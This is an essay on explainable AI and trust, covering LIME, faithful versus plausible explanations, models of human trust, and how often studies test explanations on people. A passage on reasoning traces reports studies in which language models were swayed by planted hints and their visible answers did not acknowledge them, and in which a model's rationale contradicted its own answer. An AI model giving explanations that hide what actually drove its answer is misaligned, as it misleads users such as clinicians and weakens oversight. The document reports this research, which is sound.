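# Explanation and trust in explainable AI research

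## What explainable AI is and why it promised trust

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods for explaining to people why an AI system produced an output. Demand for them grew with machine learning. Early AI programs worked in explicit logical steps, and a programmer could print those steps as an explanation of sorts. A modern neural network learns its behaviour from data and stores it as a very large set of numbers, which nobody can read as reasons. Researchers began to build tools to supply the reasons afterwards, and many expected that people who saw the reasons would come to trust the system.

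A doctor reading a breast scan might see that an AI system has labelled it "malignant" and coloured one region of the tissue red as the reason. She has to decide whether to order a biopsy, but she cannot see the computation that produced the label, and she may know little about how often the system is wrong.

### Kinds of explanation

The red patch is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. On an image, the scores usually appear as a heat map; in a patient's written record, they are attached to words or symptoms. The system might instead show similar examples, such as earlier scans that resemble this one, with their diagnoses. A counterfactual would show her what would have changed the answer, for instance that the same mass with a smooth edge would have been classified as "benign". Stated confidence, such as "malignant,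 94%", gives no reason for the answer, though designers often display it next to explanations that do.

Systems built on language models can also write rationales and reasoning traces. A written rationale is a sentence or two justifying the answer, such as a remark about an irregular mass. A reasoning trace is the text the model writes before its final answer, and it can be very long.

Some method has to compute the red patch, and what the doctor may conclude from the patch depends on the method. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the first that became popular. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier, meaning any system that sorts inputs into categories, without looking inside. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out.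 It runs every copy through the classifier and records how probable "malignant" comes out each time. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to those results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and highlights the few patches that pushed hardest towards the answer. In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where f is the classifier and g is a candidate simple model. L measures how badly g imitates f, with πₓ making errors near x count for more, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

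So the doctor's patch would describe a small stand-in model that imitates the real one on inputs similar to this scan. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers simple enough that they knew which features mattered (at most ten per input), and it recovered more than 90% of those features. They also warned that there may be no faithful explanation of this simple kind when a classifier behaves very irregularly even on inputs close to the one being explained.

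### Plausible and faithful explanations

If the red patch sits exactly on a lump that the doctor had already noticed, it will probably convince her, but it may still be wrong about what the network used. The network could have reacted to a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of its images, while a poor attribution method coloured the lump anyway. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible when it convinces people and faithful when it accurately represents the model's reasoning process. The doctor cannot tell whether the patch is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation.

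An inaccurate explanation can also help users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over a text that marks random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would find the maps that mark meaningful words more convincing, so they would follow the model when it was right and make fewer mistakes, even though every map would misreport what the model had used.

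Medical papers often check heat maps by asking clinicians how sensible the maps look, which measures plausibility. For *PulmoX-Net*, a system that classifies chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps and gave them a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from images that the system had classified correctly, so the review did not test how the maps look when the system is wrong. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reports a worse result for an older method. A radiologist judged 150 of that method's heat maps and found that 37 marked the slice of the scan that contained the lesion and none marked the lesion's core. It is unclear whether the maps misrepresented what the network was using or accurately showed that it was using the wrong part of the scan.

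To test faithfulness, researchers have to interfere with the system. They can erase the red region and see whether the network still answers "malignant". They can also replace the network's learned numbers with random ones. If a method still produces the same picture, it explains nothing about the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) restates this result, which dates from 2018. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests in some cases, because simplifying loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

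Readers can easily miss the gap in text because language models write fluently whether or not the text reflects their computation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes the models' explanations of themselves as plausible by default, and warns that a doctor who accepts an unfaithful one without checking could give the wrong treatment. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models for an answer, a confidence score and a one-sentence rationale about mammograms. They then replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank image, or left it out. Without the mammogram, MedGemma, a model with medical training, still assigned a standard assessment category every time, with confidence of about 95 out of 100, although "none of the above" was an option. On a real scan, another model,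 InternVL, chose the correct category, which calls for further imaging, but its rationale described a normal breast. A test of accuracy alone would have counted that answer as a success. None of the four models beat the strategy of always naming the most common assessment category, so the experiment shows how confidence and rationales can fail but is much weaker evidence of how often they fail in stronger systems.

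Reasoning traces raise the same problem. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace faithful if it carries the information from the question to the answer. If the trace is unfaithful, the model takes a shortcut from question to answer, and changing the trace would not change the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, looked for shortcuts by planting misleading hints in multiple-choice questions for open-weight models. A keyword count found that about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers shown to users did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases from the same data in which a model gave the answer that the hint pointed to. The trace and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across the twelve models. A doctor who reads only the explanation shown with a diagnosis may therefore miss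 an influence that the trace mentions.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a system under uncertainty and at some risk. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) takes the element of risk from psychological work on trust between people in organisations, where a person with nothing at stake does not need trust. The doctor has plenty at stake, since a wrong call means a missed cancer or a needless biopsy. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system that would justify her trust, such as accuracy on scans like the ones she reads. She may trust an unreliable tool because its red patches fall where she would have drawn them, and she may refuse to trust an excellent one.

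Reliance is a behaviour. A doctor relies on an AI system when she acts on its advice. Reliance usually goes with trust, but it doesn't have to. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people may have to rely on a system they do not highly trust. A doctor with sixty scans left at the end of a shift could easily be in that position. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied on AI more than on human experts, even though they trusted the experts more and were under no such pressure.

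Trust and behaviour also diverged in an experiment on X-rays of arms and hands. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 94 radiographers and student radiographers a heat map and then the AI's diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and it missed one abnormality with 99.3% confidence. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust appropriately fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified staff. Wrong advice still seems to have influenced participants. On the examinations that the AI got wrong, overall accuracy fell from 62.3% before any feedback to 57.5% after all of it, and students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%. The 57.5% figure rests on only 92 decisions, and Rainey and colleagues do not report the drop as statistically significant, so it illustrates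 the effect but does not prove it.

Whether reliance is good depends on the advice. Overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates four outcomes for a person who makes a first decision alone and then sees advice that conflicts with it. For the doctor they look like this:

| Her first reading | The AI's advice | What she does | Result |
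| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her reading | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her reading | Underreliance |

Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. It requires more than a high rate of correct decisions. If the system is right on 95 scans out of 100 and the doctor accepts all its advice, she will also be right 95 times, but Raees and Papangelis argue that in such cases the person is merely complying. She also accepts the wrong advice on the other five scans, where her judgement could have helped a patient.

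Trust calibration means bringing a person's trust into line with the system's actual trustworthiness. Researchers on industrial automation developed the idea to help operators decide when to depend on their tools, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). The paper also gives a stricter standard, under which the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A doctor who trusts a good system because its interface looks expensive has the right amount of trust only by luck, since she would trust a bad system with the same interface just as much. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) ties calibration to the system's capability under the conditions that users actually meet, so a tool that deserves trust on one hospital's scans may not deserve it on another's. Even if the doctor knows that the system errs on one scan in ten, she still can't tell from that figure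 whether it is wrong about a particular scan.

### How trust became a stated purpose

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues start from the practical concern that people will not use a model or a prediction they do not trust. They distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor uses her own knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. They present explanation as an important part of "getting humans to trust and use machine learning", provided the explanations are faithful and intelligible.

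Their best-known experiment instead tested whether explanations could reduce trust in a bad classifier. They deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and 10 of the 27 said they trusted it to work in the real world. After they saw heat maps for the same ten pictures, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is good evidence that explanations can expose a flaw to people who know what such a flaw looks like. But the students never judged a good classifier, so one who grew suspicious of everything would have scored as well as one who understood the maps.

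In a second test, people did choose between a better and a worse model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to sort texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One scored 94.0% on the usual test data by relying on accidental cues, such as the word "Posting" in message headers, but only 57.3% on web pages collected separately. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% on the test data and 69.0% on the web pages. After comparing explanations, crowd workers without expertise in machine learning mostly picked the better classifier, even though it had the lower score on the usual test data.

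Elsewhere, the paper emphasises winning trust. When an image classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that such an explanation enhances trust in the classifier, even though its top answer was wrong, because the mistake was reasonable. That can be sensible for someone judging a model as a whole, but for the doctor, who has one scan in front of her, reasonable-looking errors are the dangerous ones. Visser and colleagues see both uses of explanation in the paper, but find that its general statement of purpose favours trusting correct predictions and neglects detecting wrong ones.

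DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on explainable AI from May 2017 to 2021. The agency's page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* gives the aim as enabling people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The programme was meant to serve people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its alerts to pursue. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe how the programme would judge success. Teams would run experiments in which people did a task with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and also with an ordinary system that could not explain itself. One planned measure was "appropriate trust and reliance", which Gunning and Aha define as the user's ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and when not to.

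A doctor who trusted the system completely would not meet that definition, however satisfied she was with its heat maps. The definition requires users to judge each recommendation on its merits, which is much closer to appropriate reliance than to trust as an attitude. DARPA also funded a modest amount of psychology research. Eleven teams built explainable systems and tested them on users, while one worked on psychological theories of explanation.

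The wider literature sometimes omits the word "appropriately" from DARPA's definition. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) describe a simpler assumption, commonly held, that explanations raise trust. Some researchers call this the explainability-trust hypothesis. An explanation that made the doctor more willing to accept every "malignant" label on her screen would raise her trust, but it would not meet DARPA's requirement that the trust be appropriate.

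## How people come to trust a system

An explanation can change a doctor's trust in an AI system only if it affects something her trust is based on. Psychologists and engineers had proposed accounts of what trust is based on long before LIME existed. They mostly began with trust between people and later adapted their models to automated machinery. Peters and Visser (2023) complain in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that XAI papers tend to use this work superficially or rely on common sense about trust.

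### Vulnerability and the qualities people look for

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to her, and is willing to depend on this whether or not she can monitor or control that party. In this sense, a doctor trusts an AI system if she is willing to cancel a biopsy because the system labelled the scan "benign", even though she can't check how it arrived at the label.

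Being vulnerable means having something to lose. Mayer and colleagues include vulnerability in their definition of trust because several things that don't involve it can look like trust. An employee may cooperate smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him, so he runs little risk. Most people who leave the house unarmed each morning never consider the danger. Mayer and colleagues, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, call this confidence, whereas trust involves recognizing a risk and accepting it. They also separate trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes the bearer of bad news, his staff can predict his reaction, but that makes them less willing to bring him any. Similarly, a heat map that helped the doctor predict the system's next answer might not make her trust it, because she might learn to predict bad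 answers.

Her willingness depends partly on what Mayer and colleagues call her propensity to trust, a stable trait that matters most before she knows anything about the other party. Her willingness also depends on three qualities she perceives in the other party. Ability is skill in the relevant domain, benevolence is wanting to do her good apart from any profit, and integrity is keeping to principles she finds acceptable. Even when she perceives all three, a high risk can stop her from acting on her trust. She may trust the system and still read every scan herself because a missed cancer can do so much harm.

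Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to parties who seem to act with a will of their own, so it does not carry over to software without some changes. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, made those changes. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. They also replaced the three human qualities with performance, process and purpose, in definitions that Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) quote in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* For the doctor, the two sets line up roughly like this:

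| In a person | In an automated system | The doctor's question | What could help her answer it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Performance: how well it achieves the user's goals | How often is it right on scans like this one? | Test results and her own experience |
| Integrity | Process: whether its algorithms suit the situation | Does it use the tissue or a mark left by the scanner? | A faithful heat map |
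| Benevolence | Purpose: whether it is on the user's side | Did its makers build it for patients like mine? | Documents on its intended use |

An explanation of a single answer bears most directly on process. It can also affect the doctor's view of performance indirectly. If she learns that the network relies on scanner marks, she should expect it to fail at a hospital with other scanners. It has almost no bearing on purpose. Singh and Mayer argue that nobody can judge the trustworthiness of an AI system without considering the organisations that use it. If the doctor suspects that the vendor tuned the system to sell more follow-up tests, a red patch in the right place won't and shouldn't reassure her.

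### Reasoning, analogy and feeling

Lee and See also describe three routes from such information to trust. The analytic route relies on evidence. The doctor reads the validation study, compares the red patches with the tissue and thinks about where the system is likely to fail. The analogical route relies on the system's category or reputation. She may judge it by a regulator's approval or by its resemblance to software that worked well for her. The affective route relies on feeling, such as the ease that comes after a month without an unpleasant surprise. Lee and See argue that feeling plays a large part in trust, because people often lack the time or knowledge for analysis.

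XAI designers usually have the analytic route in mind, but the same red patch can also build trust through the other routes. The doctor may see any explanation as a sign of a serious medical product. Or she may feel reassured because the picture looks like those in her textbooks, without comparing the patch with anything.

*Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995) similarly distinguishes two kinds of trust among colleagues. Cognition-based trust rests on beliefs about the other person's competence and reliability, while affect-based trust rests on an emotional bond in which each believes the other cares about them. A feature attribution can inform the doctor's beliefs but can hardly create a bond. A conversational system might create one, since it can write its rationale in a warm and attentive tone. Schlicker and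 colleagues point out that humanlike design can raise trust, and that developers can add it to any system, however badly the system performs its task.

Much of the doctor's trust is in place before she sees any explanation. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed research on trust in automation and sorted its sources into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, task difficulty and the person's confidence in her own skill. Visser and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that machine operators left automation switched off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Learned trust comes from experience, and Hoff and Bashir divide it into what a person brings to the first encounter, such as the product's reputation, and what she learns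 while using it.

An explanation mainly affects what a person learns while using a system. Two doctors with different prior beliefs can see the same heat map and end up trusting the system to very different degrees, and an experimenter who averages their responses may find little effect. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, a 2025 model from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes one belief that could matter a good deal here. Some people expect machines to be nearly perfect and think a machine should be abandoned after one error. An explanation that exposed a single bad inference might lead such a person to give up a system that performed better than she did. The model also includes the hypothesis, left for others to test, that general beliefs like this lose influence as people learn more about the particular system.

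### Judging hidden qualities from cues

None of these models explains how a person gets from a system's real qualities to her opinion of them. Schlicker and colleagues try to fill that gap with their trustworthiness assessment model, which borrows from research on how people judge one another's personalities. Nobody can see extraversion, so an observer infers it from talkativeness or colourful clothes, and is sometimes wrong. Likewise, the doctor can't observe the AI system's trustworthiness, so she infers it from cues.

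An explanation is one cue among many. Schlicker and colleagues list it with the look of the interface, the time the system takes to answer, its reported accuracy, a certification label, a crash and the maker's logo. According to their model, her assessment will be accurate only if four conditions hold, and a heat map can fail at each of them:

- The cue must be relevant, meaning that it goes along with actual trustworthiness. A map that colours the lump whatever the network used is no guide to the network's quality.
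- It must be available. The hospital may have bought a version without heat maps.
- The doctor must detect it, which is less likely with sixty scans left or if the map sits behind a small link.
- She must also interpret it properly and give it the right weight. She might take a patch on the lump as proof that "malignant" is correct, when it shows at most where the network looked.

Better attribution methods improve only the relevance of cues. People can still easily give good cues the wrong weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite studies in which a few personal experiences with a system swayed lay people more than large-scale test results did.

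The Air Force model similarly divides "transparency" into three parts. Explainability is the machine's output, interpretability is the user's processing of that output, and understanding is the user's resulting mental picture of the system. A developer who adds heat maps supplies the output, but the user still has to process it and form that picture. In the model, trust is also only one of several attitudes that lead to behaviour, so a change in trust may not change behaviour.

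In the trustworthiness assessment model, whether a system is trustworthy depends on the person assessing it. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a novice who would accept a diagnostic system with 85% accuracy and an expert who would want 95%, because each compares it with what they could do alone. Two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, may both require 90% accuracy from a system that detects skin cancer. If it reaches 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it is trustworthy only for the patient with light skin.

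Cues also pass from person to person. For example, a developer tests a system and publishes an accuracy figure. A certifier issues a label based on that figure and some tests of its own, a hospital manager buys the system because of the label, and a doctor hears from a colleague that it is good. Each of them saves the next person work, but each applies their own standards, and the recommendation the doctor hears may rest on an error made early in the chain.

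*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* is a theoretical paper and does not test its model. Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues provide some support in *Trustworthy enough?*, which used the model to study how people assess a medical agent built on a language model. Participants differed in their benchmarks, in their own theories of how such systems work and in how they looked for and used cues. Third-party involvement in developing and testing the agent was also crucial to their assessments. An explanation is therefore only one of several possible influences on how people assess a system.

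### Trusting a good system for a bad reason

A person can infer the right level of trust from the wrong cue. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) provides terms for describing this error. It uses "contract" for what the person trusts the system to do, which might be to read scans like hers accurately or to treat patients of different races equally. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. Trust is warranted if this capability causes the trust, so that changing the capability would change the trust.

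The doctor who trusts an accurate system because its interface looks expensive fails this test. Her reasoning isn't baseless, since a large budget may pay for both a polished interface and a better model. Jacovi and colleagues accept that her trust would not be betrayed as long as the system remained good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise allows for trust that is appropriate without being warranted. A researcher who compared only the doctor's trust with the system's accuracy would find her perfectly calibrated. The fault would show only after something changed, for instance if the vendor shipped a faulty update and kept the same interface.

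An unfaithful explanation can also leave her with unwarranted trust. If she trusts a network because of heat maps that stay the same even when researchers randomise it, then destroying what the network has learned cannot reduce her trust. Her trust would therefore be unwarranted even if the intact network were excellent.

The test is harder to apply to second-hand reasons. Suppose the doctor trusts the system because a colleague checked it on 500 old scans. She knows nothing about how it works, but if it had been worse, the colleague would have found more errors and told her. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust, meaning trust based on how the system behaves under evaluation, and they count it as warranted provided the evaluation was sound. It becomes less warranted as the evaluation goes out of date, for example if the colleague checked last year's version.

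Explanations mainly serve what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, which requires that the user understand the system's real reasoning and that this reasoning match her idea of how someone ought to reason about the problem. The doctor has such ideas about breast tissue, but most patients don't, so they would gain no intrinsic trust from the same heat map, however simple it was.

Jacovi and colleagues also show how an explanation can help with a system that seems worthless. A system might be right on half of all scans, which is no better than chance. If an explanation shows that it is usually right on one type of tissue and usually wrong on another, the doctor can tell which answers to trust and which to distrust, even though the system's average accuracy is unchanged.

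### Distrust as a separate dimension

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) argued in *Trust and Distrust* that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, whereas most research on trust in automation treats distrust as low trust. Trust grows from expecting someone to do good things, and distrust from expecting them to do harm. A person with low trust lacks hope and confidence, while a person with high distrust is wary and watchful. Someone can have high trust and high distrust at once, as when business partners pursue the partnership's opportunities while monitoring each other.

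Visser and colleagues think that XAI needs the distinction between trust and distrust. Raising the doctor's trust reduces underreliance, but lowering it reduces overreliance only by making her rely less on all advice, including good advice. To reject only the bad advice, she must be able to find reasons not to rely on a particular answer. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust leaves out that ability, since it describes willingness to depend on someone regardless of whether one can monitor them. A doctor with high trust and some distrust would use the system on every scan while watching for the cases it gets wrong. On this account, an explanation can affect both trust and distrust by showing her reasons to rely on an answer and reasons to suspect it.

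Visser and colleagues report that the two-dimensional view has rarely been tested and that work supporting it mostly restates common-sense assumptions. Peters and Visser collect the available evidence. One reanalysis of a widely used trust questionnaire found that its trust and distrust items formed two related factors. Scharowski validated questionnaires for AI and, in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, also recommends considering both trust and distrust. However, people often answer negatively worded items differently, which alone can produce a second factor. Studies of online banking and shopping found trust and distrust coexisting, but some researchers assumed that both had the same causes, so they could not test whether the causes differ. In psychology experiments outside AI, distrust improved memory and creativity, and in one of them people in a trusting frame of mind accepted more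 misinformation. Peters and Visser acknowledge that researchers still have to work out what healthy distrust of an AI system consists of.

A simpler description of the watchful doctor needs no second dimension. Jacovi and colleagues tie trust to a contract and a context, so she might have high trust in the system on one kind of tissue and low trust on another. This description works if she knows where the system is weak, but less well if she only suspects that it has weaknesses somewhere and keeps looking for them, which is the attitude Visser and colleagues want explanations to support.

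### Comparing the system with one's own judgement

In two recent interview studies about how clinicians come to trust a system, clinicians described comparing the system with themselves. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five psychologists who screen patients for an online therapy service in Denmark. Each spent up to an hour with a system that uses patients' questionnaire answers to predict whether treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia suits them best. The screen showed the probability of each treatment, the uncertainty of that probability, and which answers counted for and against the prediction. The psychologists assessed four invented patients themselves and then looked at the system's predictions for the same patients.

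Kelly and colleagues call the result a "trust journey". The psychologists began with some hope that the tool would save time, then tried to make sense of its reasoning, weighed the risks, and decided when they would rely on it. Their trust depended largely on whether the tool agreed with their own judgement. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and then wondered whether both might be wrong. Once they trusted the tool, a single disagreement made them pause but did not end their trust. They would let the system send clear cases on to an interview, but one would not let it reject anybody.

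One patient with a fear of bridges had low scores on all the usual questionnaires, and the psychologists found him hard to diagnose. The system predicted a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to a question where he had reported one. Several psychologists had overlooked that answer. They could check the record and see that the system was right, which gave them a better reason to trust it on that patient than agreement with their own judgment.

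Agreement is weaker evidence, because it is only as good as the user's own judgement. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may lead people to rely on a system sooner and encourage confirmation bias. The psychologists had little else to judge the system by, because they had no figures on how often it was right. The five of them mostly felt positive about AI from the start, and their trust grew within one session on invented patients. Trust may develop differently over a year with real patients.

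In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff members at an HIV clinic in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The staff saw a mock-up of a system that estimates the risk that a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus, with explanations generated by LIME. They checked it against the signs they already use, especially the amount of virus in the blood and the count of an immune cell that HIV attacks. Several also wanted it to consider housing and money, because homeless patients often struggle to get their medicine. One clinician, who self-described as "inherently distrustful of AI", would consider adopting the system after using it alongside normal practice for a while.

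Wu and colleagues conclude that trust is conditional and that clinicians build it over time, but they did not observe it growing. The mock-up was static, and its risk levels were illustrations that no model had computed for those patients, so the clinicians could judge whether the system seemed sensible but could not check whether it was right.

One clinician said that if the system rated a patient high-risk and they thought the risk was moderate, they might open the explanation to find out why, but they probably wouldn't bother if they agreed with the rating. This saves time in a busy clinic and directs attention to cases where either the clinician or the system must be wrong. But when both make the same mistake, the clinician is unlikely to read the explanation that might have exposed it.

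## Does explainability research neglect trust?

Mayer and colleagues published their model of trust in 1995, and Lee and See adapted it to machines in 2004, so both models were available when researchers began building tools like LIME. Critics complain that few of these researchers paid attention to either. Some critics say that XAI researchers rarely test explanations on people. Others say that researchers promise trust without defining or measuring it, or that they measure it but ignore what psychologists know about how it forms. Each complaint needs its own evidence, since one could be true and the others false. A few critics make the opposite complaint, that XAI researchers think about trust too much.

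### Testing explanations on people

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) made an early version of the complaint in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*. The title alludes to a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers designing for themselves. Miller and colleagues thought AI researchers were likewise building explanations for themselves. To check, they went through 23 items on a reading list for a 2017 XAI workshop, compiled by the organisers from researchers' suggestions. They set aside a survey of cognitive science and judged 17 of the other 22 to be on topic. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Four of the remaining 14 used data from studies of human behaviour, including the LIME paper.

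Miller and colleagues called this a light scan, and 14 papers can't show much about a whole field. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) did a similar review of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Only 22% included a user study, and 23% of those, about 16 papers, recruited experts in the relevant field. A third of the 312 papers offered only examples that looked convincing. Over the period, this became less common and quantitative tests slightly more common, but the share of papers with user studies stayed near 20%. Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices, which may contain some user studies, so the true share may be a little higher.

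*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more alarming figure. Suh and colleagues worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on XAI. A narrower search for terms that suggest human evaluation left 253. They read these and found that 128 had a human study, 109 did not and 16 were off topic. The 128 papers with a human study are 0.7% of the 18,254.

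The true share is probably much higher, because the narrower search could easily miss a paper with a user study. It covered only titles and abstracts, and it required a word such as "user" or "human" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". An abstract that mentioned only a "user study", or said that twelve radiologists took part, would not match. The 18,254 papers also include any that mention explainable AI in the title or abstract. A researcher who used LIME to see what drives a model of crop yields would be counted as failing to test the explanations on people, even if they proposed no method and promised users nothing. Suh and colleagues accept that some scientific papers don't need human testing and expect these to be a small minority, but they did not count them.

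Suh and colleagues also point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. This supports their general conclusion better than it supports the number in their title. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 had been among the 18,254, they would have made up 3.3%.

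Another position paper, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), gives a newer count. It used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. The model classified 11% of them as claiming to include a user study. In smaller sets from 2025, the figure was about 19% at a computer vision conference and 20% at a language processing conference. The model's answers matched the researchers' own in 22 of 25 spot checks, so the 11% could be off by a fair amount. Many of the 617 papers study the inner workings of neural networks, and their results may never have been meant for users.

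| Count | Papers counted | Share tested on people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miller and colleagues | 14 testable papers from a 2017 reading list | 29% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 machine learning conference papers, 2023–2025 | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers that mention XAI | 0.7% (probably too low) |

For papers that introduce a method, a reasonable estimate is therefore between one in ten and one in four. Papers that cite the 2017 warning by Miller and colleagues seem no more likely to test their explanations on people. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues examined, 11 cited it, and six of those had run such tests, about the same rate as for the rest.

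Nauta and colleagues collect arguments for keeping people out of the evaluation. According to these arguments, users favour simple explanations close to what they already expect, and so penalise methods that report a network's behaviour accurately. Doctors would probably rate a heat map that coloured the lump above one that coloured the scanner's mark, even if the network had used the mark. Researchers can test faithfulness without users, and Miller and colleagues accept that they can do without them while a method is at an early stage. But these arguments only count against asking people which explanation they like. Researchers can still check whether explanations help people make better decisions, and they need to test explanations with people to learn how they affect trust.

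Hundreds of user studies exist, but many are weak. Pičulin and colleagues report that most lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, and that they bear little resemblance to the real users and setting. The missing comparisons matter most for trust. Without a baseline group that sees the same advice but no explanation, an experimenter can't tell whether the explanation made any difference. A placebo explanation, such as a randomly coloured heat map, contains no real information. If doctors trust the system just as much with the random map, the information in the real one did not increase their trust.

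Suh and colleagues noticed similar problems in their 128 papers. Thirteen didn't report how many participants they had. Many recruited college students, who are poor substitutes for the doctors or pilots some of these systems are meant for. Others asked people whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained grammatical errors. All of these surveys count such papers as tested on people, although the papers provide almost no evidence that the explanations work.

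### Defining and measuring trust

Most researchers who run user studies of explainable AI do not measure trust. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies from nine leading conferences on AI and human-computer interaction, and list 31 as measuring trust. Other papers measured whether people understood the model, found it easy to use or did better at a task with its help. This is hardly neglect, since some studies, such as one testing whether explanations help programmers find bugs, have no need to measure trust.

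The measures of trust were often limited, though. Nine of the 31 papers used questionnaires that the researchers had written, and five of these asked people to rate just one statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation". A single rating can't distinguish a doctor who thinks the system is accurate from one who thinks its makers are honest. About as many papers used a published questionnaire, and some recorded how often people agreed with the system.

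The LIME paper set an unhelpful example. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,156 articles from 2000 to 2023 that measured people's trust in AI of any kind, including robots and self-driving cars. The LIME paper was by far the most cited of these, with 9,120 citations by May 2023, while the next had 700. Yet Benk and colleagues point out that it never defines trust. A definition would have mattered more in the husky and wolf experiment, where students said whether they trusted a classifier and their answers had no consequences. It would have made little difference when people chose between two classifiers, because one of them did work better.

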